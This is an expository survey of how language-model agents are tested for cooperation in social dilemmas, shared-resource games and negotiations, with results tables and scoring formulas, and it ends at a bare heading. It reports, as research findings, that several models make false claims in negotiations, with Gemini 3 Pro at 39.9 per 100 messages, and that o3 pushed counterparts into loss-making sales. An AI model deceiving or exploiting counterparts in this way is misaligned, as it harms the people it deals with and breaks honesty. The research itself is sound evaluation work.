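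The proof uses grim trigger throughout, meaning that everyone follows the cooperative plan until someone departs from it, and then everyone returns to the old equilibrium. With mediators and contracts, the plan includes proposing, approving and accepting the right design. For the simpler version of reputation, and for histories that go back only a few rounds, like those used in the experiments, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that the cooperative outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so the threats behind it may not be credible.

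The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism. If B will defect in every round whatever A does, A's best reply is to defect too. If B won't sign the contract, A's signature has no effect. If B won't delegate, the mediator can do nothing for A that A couldn't do alone. So only an experiment can show which equilibrium a group of models reaches.

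### CoopEval's scores

In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the average when everybody cooperates. The last column gives the mean scores that Tewolde and colleagues report. The other columns give their payoffs for each game, rescaled here in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
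| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Game-theoretic mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the average score over all models equals the share of cooperative moves, because each cooperative move raises the total score by the same amount and contract payments cancel out. Without a mechanism, models therefore cooperated in about 10% of their Prisoner's Dilemma moves. GPT-4o, one of six entries, cooperated about half the time and accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, while the newer models almost always defected.

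A single model's score is harder to interpret. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, because the other players exploited it. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than full cooperation would yield, by collecting payments from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56 with contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. Contracts produced the largest joint gain on average, but the models shared it unequally.

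The ranking of the mechanisms also depends on the games. Contracts lead mediators almost entirely because of the public goods game, and plain repetition did best in the trust game. Part of the gap between contracts and mediators reflects weak players. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good, whereas the right move was usually obvious once all the players had signed a contract.

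High scores under these mechanisms don't show that a model is kind. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons that models gave, and most were about maximizing their own points and equilibrium play. The models cooperated because the rules made it profitable, as the mechanisms were designed to do. That is reassuring for a marketplace designer who can enforce payments, but less so where nobody can enforce them or the parties can't compensate one another. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to anyone who receives it as payment.

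### Reputation and gossip

The poor results for reputation are the most surprising in the study. Giving models information about their partners' partners lowered the mean score from 0.321 to 0.227. It should have helped, because a record of only a player's own moves makes someone who punished a defector look like a defector. Models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

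In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, the score also fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the probability of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Scores tended to be higher when models saw fewer past rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. If so, the low scores partly reflect poor reading comprehension. Tewolde and colleagues also note that when partners keep changing, a few defectors may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions, and free-riding is easier to get away with.

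CoopEval's records are always true because the software writes them. In real markets, reputations spread through reviews and gossip, and people or agents can lie in both. A test of gossip would replace the automatic record with messages. After each match, players would tell others what happened, and later partners would decide whom to believe. The evaluator could then compare the messages with the actual moves to distinguish agents that slander their partners from agents that ignore accurate warnings. Asking models directly whom they consider trustworthy would also help, because social norms differ on whether someone who refuses to help a known defector deserves a bad reputation.

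### Do smarter models cooperate less?

Some early chatbots seemed nicer than people. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 cooperated almost unconditionally when a program defected in less than about 30% of rounds. GPT-3.5 was similarly forgiving, while people in earlier experiments more often played strategies resembling tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The newer Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its partner always cooperated.

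The setup favored the older models. A random partner doesn't react to a model's moves, so cooperating with it never improves the model's score, and the models were instructed to get as many points as possible in the long run. A model couldn't know at the start that its partner was random, but after dozens of rounds Llama 3's "exploitative" play fit that goal better.

Not all early models were forgiving. In the 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, although it became more forgiving when told that the other player could make mistakes. The version later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* adds games against people.

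Then came reasoning models, and several of them gave much less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning from four companies. They ran each game 100 times per model. These are the numbers of runs in which the models cooperated in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Without reasoning | Cooperated | With reasoning | Cooperated |
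|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 |

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before a one-round public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. This is better evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison of two products, which may differ in many other ways. But GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", so the steps can suggest a goal as well as lengthen the reasoning.

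Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it took advantage of their contributions. A company that compared agents by their individual scores in mixed groups would pick o1, but if every company did so, they would all earn less than if they had all picked GPT-4o.

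Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used a longer public goods game. Seven agents each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Contributions grew by 60% before the members of a group divided them equally. With all seven in one group, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token given, while the group got 1.6. In each round, agents could choose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about the same as the 18.3 contributed by people in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4.

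However, the amount contributed does not fully measure success. GPT-4o-mini gave more than GPT-4o (14.9 tokens against 13.7) but earned less per round (41.4 against 48.1). Sanctions can explain the difference. A punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, destroying all four, whereas a reward moves a token from one agent to another. GPT-4o-mini issued one punishment for every two rewards, and GPT-4o issued almost none. People in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Cooperation among models that rarely punish might break down if one agent persistently free-rides, which is unlikely to happen in a test with seven copies of one model.

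The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models had largely disappeared in one-round games by the time of CoopEval. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether reasoning was on or off, and so did Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models have written.

Much of the evidence contradicts the idea that smarter models cooperate less. Reasoning barely changed how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without it. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure comes from a single run. In Affonso's ten-round games, Anthropic's large models cooperated in 69% to 72% of rounds and its small ones in 39% to 40%. GPT-5.4 cooperated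 in 48.4%, compared with 6.3% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, which suggests that training choices affect cooperation more than intelligence does.

The results also come from different tasks. Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in CoopEval's one-round games but cooperated 56.8% of the time in Affonso's ten-round games. A model that follows incentives closely would do both, since cooperating can raise its score only when there is a later round. The Claude models' behavior is harder to explain by incentives alone. Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last of Affonso's rounds, where it had nothing to gain, while Sonnet 4.5 defected in CoopEval when told to maximize its own points. These are different models, but the contrast is consistent with Claude being generous by default and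 obeying an instruction to be selfish.

The evidence indicates that reasoning often makes a model better at finding the move that serves its goal. If the goal is selfish, that move is to defect in a one-round dilemma, but it may be to cooperate in a repeated game or under a good contract. When nobody has told the model to be selfish, what it does depends largely on how its developer trained it. An evaluator studying the effect of reasoning should switch it on and off in the same model, keep the instructions fixed and include at least one game in which a selfish player does better by cooperating.

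### Shared resources

In a shared-resource game, players decide how much to take, rather than how much to give as in the games so far. Suppose five fishers share a lake with 100 fish, and the fish that remain at the end of each month double in number, up to the lake's limit of 100. If each fisher takes 10 fish a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the fishers can continue at that rate forever. If each takes 12, 40 remain and grow to only 80. After a second month at that rate, 20 remain and grow to 40, and the fishers take all of those in the third month.

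Such a game tests foresight as well as restraint, because the damage builds up over time without anyone having to intend it. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, a simulator with three shared-resource scenarios. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim and found that all but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource. Even the best model's groups survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between agents was key to success. The models are now more than two years old, so these figures are of historical interest, but the design is still in use.

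*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes runs in which five copies of one model try to obtain as much of a shared resource as they can without exhausting it. In one variant, the prompt also gives the largest amount that every agent can take without the resource shrinking. Piatti and colleagues called this *universalization*, after the moral question "what if everybody did that?" If groups survive longer with the added sentence, at least some of the earlier failures came from not foreseeing the consequences. If they collapse anyway, the agents either can't agree on limits or won't keep to them. However, the added sentence may also suggest to the model that restraint is expected, so the comparison doesn't test foresight alone.

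Survival rate is a crude score because a group can keep the lake from collapsing without cooperating well. All five agents could go hungry because none of them fished, or four could hold back while the fifth took whatever was left. An evaluator should therefore report the total catch and each agent's share of it alongside the survival rate. Five copies of one model may also find it easier to agree than five different models would, so a good result doesn't show that an agent could cooperate with agents that run on other models.

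Researchers have since given the agents more ways to protect the resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim to study groups that govern themselves through rules that software can execute. This brings shared-resource tests closer to CoopEval's contracts, but scoring differs because a group that writes its own rules can write unfair ones. The evaluator therefore has to examine who proposed each rule and whom it burdens, as well as whether the fish survive.

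## Building and scoring a negotiation test

In a social dilemma, the rules fix the possible moves and their payoffs. Negotiating agents can propose many deals in their own words, so the evaluator also has to define the possible terms, decide when the agents have agreed, and score the result. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind for language models, and its rental exercise is a simple starting point.

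### Issues, points and fallbacks

The designer first chooses the issues and the options for each. In the rental exercise, a landlord and a tenant negotiate the monthly rent, from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100. Each side has a private table of points. The landlord gets 0 points for $500 and 10 for $1,500, and the tenant's points are the reverse, so the parties can only divide a fixed amount. Both sides prefer a longer lease, with 0 points for 6 months and 10 for 36 months. Because neither can see the other's table, agents may assume a conflict, compromise on 21 months and get only 5 points each. Davidson and colleagues also vary how much each side cares about each issue, which makes trades possible, like the one over Ana's shelving.

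Linked issues make a test harder. In an executive hiring exercise that Zhu and colleagues use, the parties negotiate seven issues, and the candidate can have a special assignment only with one of three start dates. An agent that settles the issues one at a time may rule out a good package before considering it.

The rules have to limit the agents to terms listed in the table, because the software has no points to assign to anything else. Davidson and colleagues therefore forbid side payments, new issues and unlisted values. An agreement that leaves any issue open counts as no deal.

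The next step is to set each side's fallback, which is what it gets without a deal. In the rental exercise both sides get zero without a deal, so almost any agreement is better than none, and the test provides little information about when an agent refuses. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) draw new price limits for each item on sale. The seller's lowest acceptable price is between 60% and 90% of the item's historical low. The buyer's highest acceptable price is between 40% of that low and slightly above the historical high. About 65% of the draws leave room for a deal, and the agents don't know which ones.

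Finally, the designer decides how much advice to give the agents. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt recommends tactics such as an ambitious opening offer and shrinking concessions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the agents the payoff formulas and probabilities but doesn't tell them what to offer. Bergemann and colleagues' test therefore partly measures how well a model carries out a given strategy, while Liang and Xu's agents have to find their own.

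### Rounds and speaking order

A test needs a limit on the number of rounds, and showing agents the round number can affect how often they agree. Davidson and colleagues allowed ten rounds. When they didn't display the round number, GPT-4 would get close to agreement on the rent and then keep making small moves towards the midpoint until the rounds ran out. Displaying it raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost 50% but made little difference to GPT-3.5's. The drawback is that an agent that knows it has the last turn can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

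Speaking first can also be an advantage, because an opening offer influences what the other side considers reasonable. Davidson and colleagues have each model play both roles and both starting positions, then average the results. In Bergemann and colleagues' test, every model plays both roles, but the seller always posts the first price. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the results can't show whether buying is harder than selling in general or only when the seller goes first.

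The layout of the prompt can affect the result. GPT-3.5's agreement rate rose from 44% to 49% when Davidson and colleagues presented the other side's messages as coming from a chat partner instead of as lines in a transcript.

### Recording an agreement

In the rental exercise, each agent starts its turn with a private note listing the terms it would accept, then writes a public message. Davidson and colleagues record a *soft agreement* if the two agents' notes list the same terms. A *hard agreement* also requires both agents to write "We agree on all issues" in their messages. The notes still have to match because both agents can write that phrase while having different terms in mind.

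The choice between the two standards changes the ranking. In self-play, Claude 2 reached soft agreement in more games than GPT-3.5 (61% versus 46%) but hard agreement in fewer (26% versus 40%), partly because models differed in how reliably they used the required phrase. Soft agreement has a more serious flaw as a record of consent, because an agent may privately consider an offer acceptable and still be holding out for a better one.

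Reading the terms from ordinary conversation is even harder. Software has to recognize that "no subletting" and "0 days of subletting" are the same term. Davidson and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract offers that simple pattern matching missed. Bergemann and colleagues point out that the meaning of a price can also be unclear. If Ben's agent mentions $7,000, it may be making an offer, asking a hypothetical question or quoting the market.

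Some negotiation tests separate talk from action. An agent can send any message, but it can make, accept or reject an offer only through a *tool call*, a structured command that the software executes. Other commands let it look up past prices, wait or quit. The software can then compute every payoff and concession without interpreting the conversation. Tool calls are the better choice for large comparisons, although an agent may lose a deal because it handles the commands badly, and people who negotiate by email don't use them.

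Zhu and colleagues compromise by letting the parties talk freely and then asking them to submit matching structured terms. On their website for negotiations between people and models, the second party must either return the first party's terms or report a misunderstanding.

### When the right result is no deal

If every case in a test has a good deal available, the test rewards agents that always say yes. Zhu and colleagues screen models with a no-deal case, a sale that no price can make acceptable to both sides. A developer wants to buy a landmark house, keep its plans secret and redevelop the site. The family will sell only if the buyer discloses its plans and the house stays residential forever. Each of 232 models negotiated with a copy of itself six times, and 149 of them walked away all six times.

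Bergemann and colleagues test refusal differently. In 200 of the 600 cases in their tournament, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum. Neither agent can know this, so each has to stick to its own limit while the other presses for a concession. The house sale instead tests whether agents recognize that their conditions are incompatible. An agent that refuses every offer would pass both tests, so the evaluator has to report results separately for cases where a deal is possible and cases where it isn't.

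### From a deal to a score

Let u₁ and u₂ be the points that a deal gives the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ their fallbacks. Each party's gain is g₁ = u₁ − d₁ or g₂ = u₂ − d₂. The usual measures are:

deal rate = number of deals / number of negotiations

normalised joint gain = (g₁ + g₂) / G*

share of party 1 = g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)

Nash product = g₁ × g₂

G* is the largest joint gain from any deal that leaves neither party below its fallback. A deal is *Pareto efficient* if no other possible deal would give one party more without giving the other less.

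Suppose a job candidate and an employer negotiate over the salary and whether the job is in the candidate's home city or away from it. Their private points are:

| | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Low salary | 0 | 60 |
| Middle salary | 20 | 30 |
| High salary | 40 | 0 |
| Home | 60 | 0 |
| Away | 0 | 20 |
| No deal | 20 | 20 |

These tables allow six deals:

| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Joint gain | Normalised | Candidate's share | Nash product | Pareto efficient |
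|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, home | 60 | 60 | 80 | 1 | 50% | 1,600 | Yes |
| Middle, home | 80 | 30 | 70 | 0.875 | 86% | 600 | Yes |
| Middle, away | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.375 | 0% | 0 | No |
| High, away | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 100% | 0 | No |
| High, home | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.75 | Below fallback | Below fallback | Yes |
| Low, away | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | Below fallback | Below fallback | Yes |

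The deal rate counts the first three deals as equal successes, even though replacing middle-away with low-home would give the candidate 40 more points and the employer 10 more. Middle-away gives the candidate exactly as many points as the fallback, so it is outside the zone of possible agreement under Zhu and colleagues' strict definition.

The choice between low-home and middle-home is harder because neither deal is a Pareto improvement on the other. Each step up in salary gives the candidate 20 points and takes 30 from the employer, so low-home has the larger joint gain. But the candidate gets 80 points from middle-home and only 60 from low-home. An agent that secures middle-home serves the candidate better, even though its joint-gain score is lower.

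The evaluator should check the fallbacks first. High-home, for example, is Pareto efficient and has a normalised joint gain of 0.75, but the employer would have been better off walking away.

Joint gain and share both compare one person's points with another's, so they depend on the units, like the sums in the concert example. If the designer doubled all the candidate's points, including the fallback, the joint gain would be 130 for middle-home and 120 for low-home, which reverses their order. The candidate's share of middle-home would also rise from 86% to 92%. The comparison is easier to defend when both tables are in dollars, although a dollar may matter more to one person than to another.

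The deal rate and Pareto efficiency don't require comparing one party's points with another's. Neither does ranking deals by their Nash product, because rescaling either party's points doesn't change the order. That ranking does require points that reflect how strongly each party prefers one option to another, not just the order of preference. The Nash product is zero for any deal that leaves one party at the fallback, the same as for no deal. It is positive when both parties do worse than their fallbacks, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

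Average scores can also mislead, depending on how they treat failed negotiations. Davidson and colleagues had models negotiate with copies of themselves over a single issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. GPT-4 reached a deal 58% of the time and got 99% of the available points in those deals. Claude 2 reached a deal 75% of the time but got only 61% of the points. With failures counted as zero, GPT-4 averaged 57% of the available points and Claude 2 averaged 46%. The deal rate alone would have put Claude 2 ahead, and an average over completed deals would have exaggerated GPT-4's lead.

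Some evaluators combine efficiency with fairness. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) sets two conditions for deals in 160 simulated trading tasks. A deal has to come within 5% of the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient outcomes, and the product of the two sides' normalised payoffs has to be at least 0.20. On the frontier itself, where the payoffs add up to 1, the second condition allows splits as uneven as about 72 to 28. Claude reached the frontier in 21.2% of cases, but many of those deals were lopsided. GPT-5.4 reached it in 14.5% of cases, and each model met both conditions only a little over 8% of the time.

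### Measuring conduct

An agent can reach a good score by lying, or by luck after misreading its own table. Evaluators therefore measure conduct separately.

Zhu and colleagues use a second language model as a judge to count false statements. They give it the transcript and both sides' private instructions, and tell it to treat the instructions as the only facts. If an agent claims to have a rival offer that its instructions don't mention, the judge counts that as a lie. The *lie rate* is the number of false claims divided by the number of messages the agent sent, so it doesn't include cases where an agent misleads by staying silent. The researchers compared the judge's decisions with those of other models and people.

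Arithmetic is easier to check. At the end of a negotiation with several issues, the agent reports how many points it thinks the deal is worth, and the software compares this with the true figure. Without this check, an evaluator could mistake a calculation error for generosity.

Breaches of instructions range from trivial to serious. Davidson and colleagues record how often an agent keeps to the word limit and uses the required format. Zhu and colleagues check the format and whether the deal respects limits such as a maximum signing bonus. An evaluator should report length and format errors separately from breaches of deal limits, since an agent that adds an explanation to correct terms has done less harm than one that promises money its principal can't pay.

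An agent that accepts a deal worse than its fallback has failed, even if the deal raises the joint gain. Liang and Xu found that the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Bergemann and colleagues count both how often an agent accepts a deal beyond its own limit and how often it induces an opponent to do so. The second count matters for cooperation because an agent that talks its opponent into a loss can end up with more than 100% of the joint gain. Bergemann and colleagues calculate shares only for deals that respect both sides' limits.

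*Reputation* measures how suitable an agent seems for repeat business. In Zhu and colleagues' version, a judge model rates the agent from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and the score is the average of the five ratings. The judge is an observer, so an evaluator who wants the counterpart's view could ask the counterpart whether it would deal with the agent again, though a counterpart that hasn't noticed a lie may well say yes.

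Davidson and colleagues also use the agents' private notes to test consistency. If an agent offers terms worse for itself than those it has just called acceptable, they count the offer as unfaithful to its reasoning. They also ask the agent what the other side would accept, and count the agent as inconsistent if it then offers more than that. This second measure is a poor measure of cooperation, since an agent may offer more than the minimum to be fair.

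### What a perfect score would be

To normalise a score, a designer must know the best possible result. Even a designer who can see both tables may have to choose whether "best" means the highest total or the most equal split, as in the concert example. Davidson and colleagues face this choice in games that combine an issue on which the parties agree with one they have to divide.

A deeper problem is that agents can profit by lying about private information. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price and a buyer's highest are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Both report their limits to a program, which completes the sale if the buyer's figure is higher and sets the price halfway between the two. If both are honest, every worthwhile sale takes place. But a seller whose true limit is $40 does better by claiming $50. The seller loses sales to buyers with limits between $40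 and $50, which would have earned at most $5 each, but makes $5 more on every other sale. Against honest buyers, the seller's average profit rises from $9 to $11.25 per negotiation.

The program could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's reported limit and paying the seller the buyer's reported limit. Neither party's report would then affect its own price. But if the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $70, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $70, and someone else has to supply the other $30.

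Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism, or set of trading rules, avoids this problem when neither side can be sure that a deal is possible. In Bergemann and colleagues' summary, no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade while also giving both sides a reason to be honest, leaving neither worse off for taking part, and balancing its budget. In the example above, the best achievable rules complete a sale only when the two limits are at least $25 apart. Under those rules, negotiators capture 84% of the possible gain and close only 56% of the worthwhile deals. An evaluator who treated 100% as the standard would blame the agents for losses that no self-interested negotiators could avoid.

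The limit depends on what the parties know and how they behave. If everyone knows that the seller would accept less than $50 and the buyer would pay more, a fixed price of $50 always works. Telling agents that a deal exists can therefore make a test easier. Two copies of a candid model can also beat the limit by telling each other the lowest and highest prices they would accept, so a near-perfect score in self-play may reflect openness that a tougher counterpart would exploit.

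An alternative is to compare agents with a game-theoretic prediction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) bases its efficiency benchmark on Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks to a fraction δ of its size after each rejection. The first proposer keeps a share x and offers the other party just as much as it would get by rejecting and proposing next, so 1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% and the other party accepts at once. But in Rubinstein's model, each party knows exactly what every deal is worth to the other. Agents without that knowledge can gain it from rejected offers, so a test that penalises every delay may penalise useful learning.

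Liang and Xu test negotiation with private information. A buyer who knows the likely demand for a product negotiates the quantity and total payment with a seller who doesn't. They compare nine models with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each party does as well as it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs based on the other's offers. Without any penalty for delay, the models captured 95.4% of the gain that fully informed parties could have achieved. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. At the test's discount rates, the delay eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible gain.

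The same negotiations can therefore look nearly perfect or quite wasteful, depending on how heavily the scoring discounts each round. Liang and Xu describe their discounting as a stress test, not an estimate of the actual loss from delay. Two more rounds between programs may take only seconds, but they could take days if a manager has to approve each offer.

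## What negotiation tests have found

Many language-model agents now find joint gains about as well as trained people do. Tactics that win an agent a larger share of those gains can help the parties reach a deal, leave the joint gain unchanged or reduce it. The effect depends on the rules of the negotiation and on how well the counterpart defends itself.

### Joint gains, compared with MBA students

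Zhu and colleagues compared models with people in a negotiation over a job offer with several issues. At the end of a negotiation course at an American business school, 23 pairs of students captured an average of 87.4% of the possible joint gain. Each model negotiated the same offer 20 times with a copy of itself. It did so once without a scaffold and once with the scaffold that tracks the other side's preferences and plans each round. These are some of the results, as fractions of the largest possible joint gain:

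| Negotiators | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 0.874 | |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while the bottom four models in the table did significantly worse. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students. Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained about ten percentage points, but the scaffold made no detectable difference to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4.

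A model that only answers each message as it comes can miss trades between issues, like the one over Ana's shelving. A running record of the other side's preferences makes these trades easier to see, so the improvement suggests that the weaker models had been missing them rather than refusing them. However, the extra text made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse at calculating the value of its own deal. In negotiations with several issues, it was correct 80.0% of the time without the scaffold and 56.8% with it.

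The comparison with students is somewhat biased toward the models, because only the models had been screened with the same job-offer exercise. Zhu and colleagues had used it to choose which models to study, and dropped those that couldn't reach a valid agreement that left neither side worse off than its fallback.

Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. In one exercise, they sold it a property, with price as the only issue. In a balanced sample of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the joint gain, and its lead was significant both with and without the scaffold. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its lead may come from the role.

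In the other exercise, the two sides negotiated a job offer with seven issues, and the students played either side. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the scaffold. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the joint gain, not significantly different from half. GPT-5 therefore did about as well as newly trained negotiators, but its advantage in haggling over a price didn't carry over to this more complex deal.

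### How often models lie

Zhu and colleagues' judge model, which compares each agent's messages with both sides' private instructions, found large differences in honesty. These are the numbers of false claims per 100 messages when different models negotiated with each other without the scaffold:

| Model | False claims per 100 messages |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 |
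| Grok 3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 |

Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 23.3% with several issues to 50.4% with one, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent arguing over a single price has to rely on stories about costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. The measure may also add to the difference, because the judge counts invented details as lies. If a brief contains few facts, more of what an agent says to justify its price will go beyond the brief.

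Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a larger share of the joint gain, but the effect was small. A one-unit increase in the gap between two agents' lie rates was associated with an extra 3.23 percentage points. If one unit means the difference between no false claims and one in every message, the gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro would correspond to only about one point. The lies may also not have caused the larger share, because models that lie more may bargain differently in other ways.

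Reputation scores didn't reliably identify agents that lied often, so they can't replace checking facts. GPT-5.2 had one of the highest lie rates but tied with GPT-5 for the best reputation score from the judge model. Across all models, agents with a better reputation than their counterpart tended to get a smaller share.

### Opening high and then conceding

Bergemann and colleagues studied which bargaining tactics win. They ran 15,000 price negotiations among five models, with every model buying from and selling to every other model and itself. In the cases where a deal was possible, the averages were:

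| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | about 94% | about 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share as both buyer and seller, and still completed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at an average of 3.04 times the lowest price it could accept, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, lowering its price in each round by about 55% of the remaining gap to its minimum.

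A seller following that pattern with a minimum price of $100 would ask for $304, then about $192, then about $141. A buyer who gives in early pays $192, and one who holds out pays $141 or less. The sequence lets the seller charge more to buyers who resist less, which economists call *price discrimination*. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the joint gain against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% against another copy of itself.

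As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, negotiated for the fewest rounds and got the smallest share, yet it also completed the fewest deals. Its share rose from 17% with the smallest budget to 30% with the largest, while o3's share as a buyer stayed between 44% and 50%. A test that used only expensive items, where the zone of possible agreement is usually wide, would have understated the difference between the two models.

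o3 was among the most cooperative of the five models by joint gain, which in a price negotiation depends only on reaching a deal, even though it left its buyers an average of 23% of the gain. It looked less cooperative in cases where no deal could benefit both sides. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, the seller accepted a loss 5% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for any other buyer. GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5% of these cases when selling to o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Such a sale makes the pair worse off because the item is worth less to the buyer than the seller's minimum, so the seller loses more than the buyer gains.

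The ranking partly reflects how well each model followed the tactical advice in its prompt. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to push into a loss.

### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues then tried to teach bargaining to two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B (8 billion and 14 billion parameters). The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. Next, they practiced against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning that rewarded valid commands, consistent offers and a larger share of the joint gain.

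Imitation made the models much tougher. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the smaller model increased its share from 32.5% to 60.6%. The larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%, which left both its principal and its counterpart worse off. No imitation-trained seller reached a share above 68% at any price level. Even with that share, the larger model would have captured only 34% of the available gain, counting failed negotiations as zero, compared with 38% before training.

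Reinforcement learning reversed most of this. The larger model closed 99.0% of possible sales to GPT-4.1, but its share fell back to 40.2%, almost exactly where it began. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. An agent got zero for its share whether it refused a deal below its own limit or accepted it, so it had nothing to gain from refusing.

The danger was clearest in the smaller model. As a seller facing o3-mini when no worthwhile deal existed, it accepted a loss in 0.25% of cases after imitation and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals made at a loss and training against several opponents. The reward counted only the agent's own gain, so a developer who wanted cooperation would also have to decide whether to reward the counterpart's gain.

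### Warmth, dominance and feigned desperation

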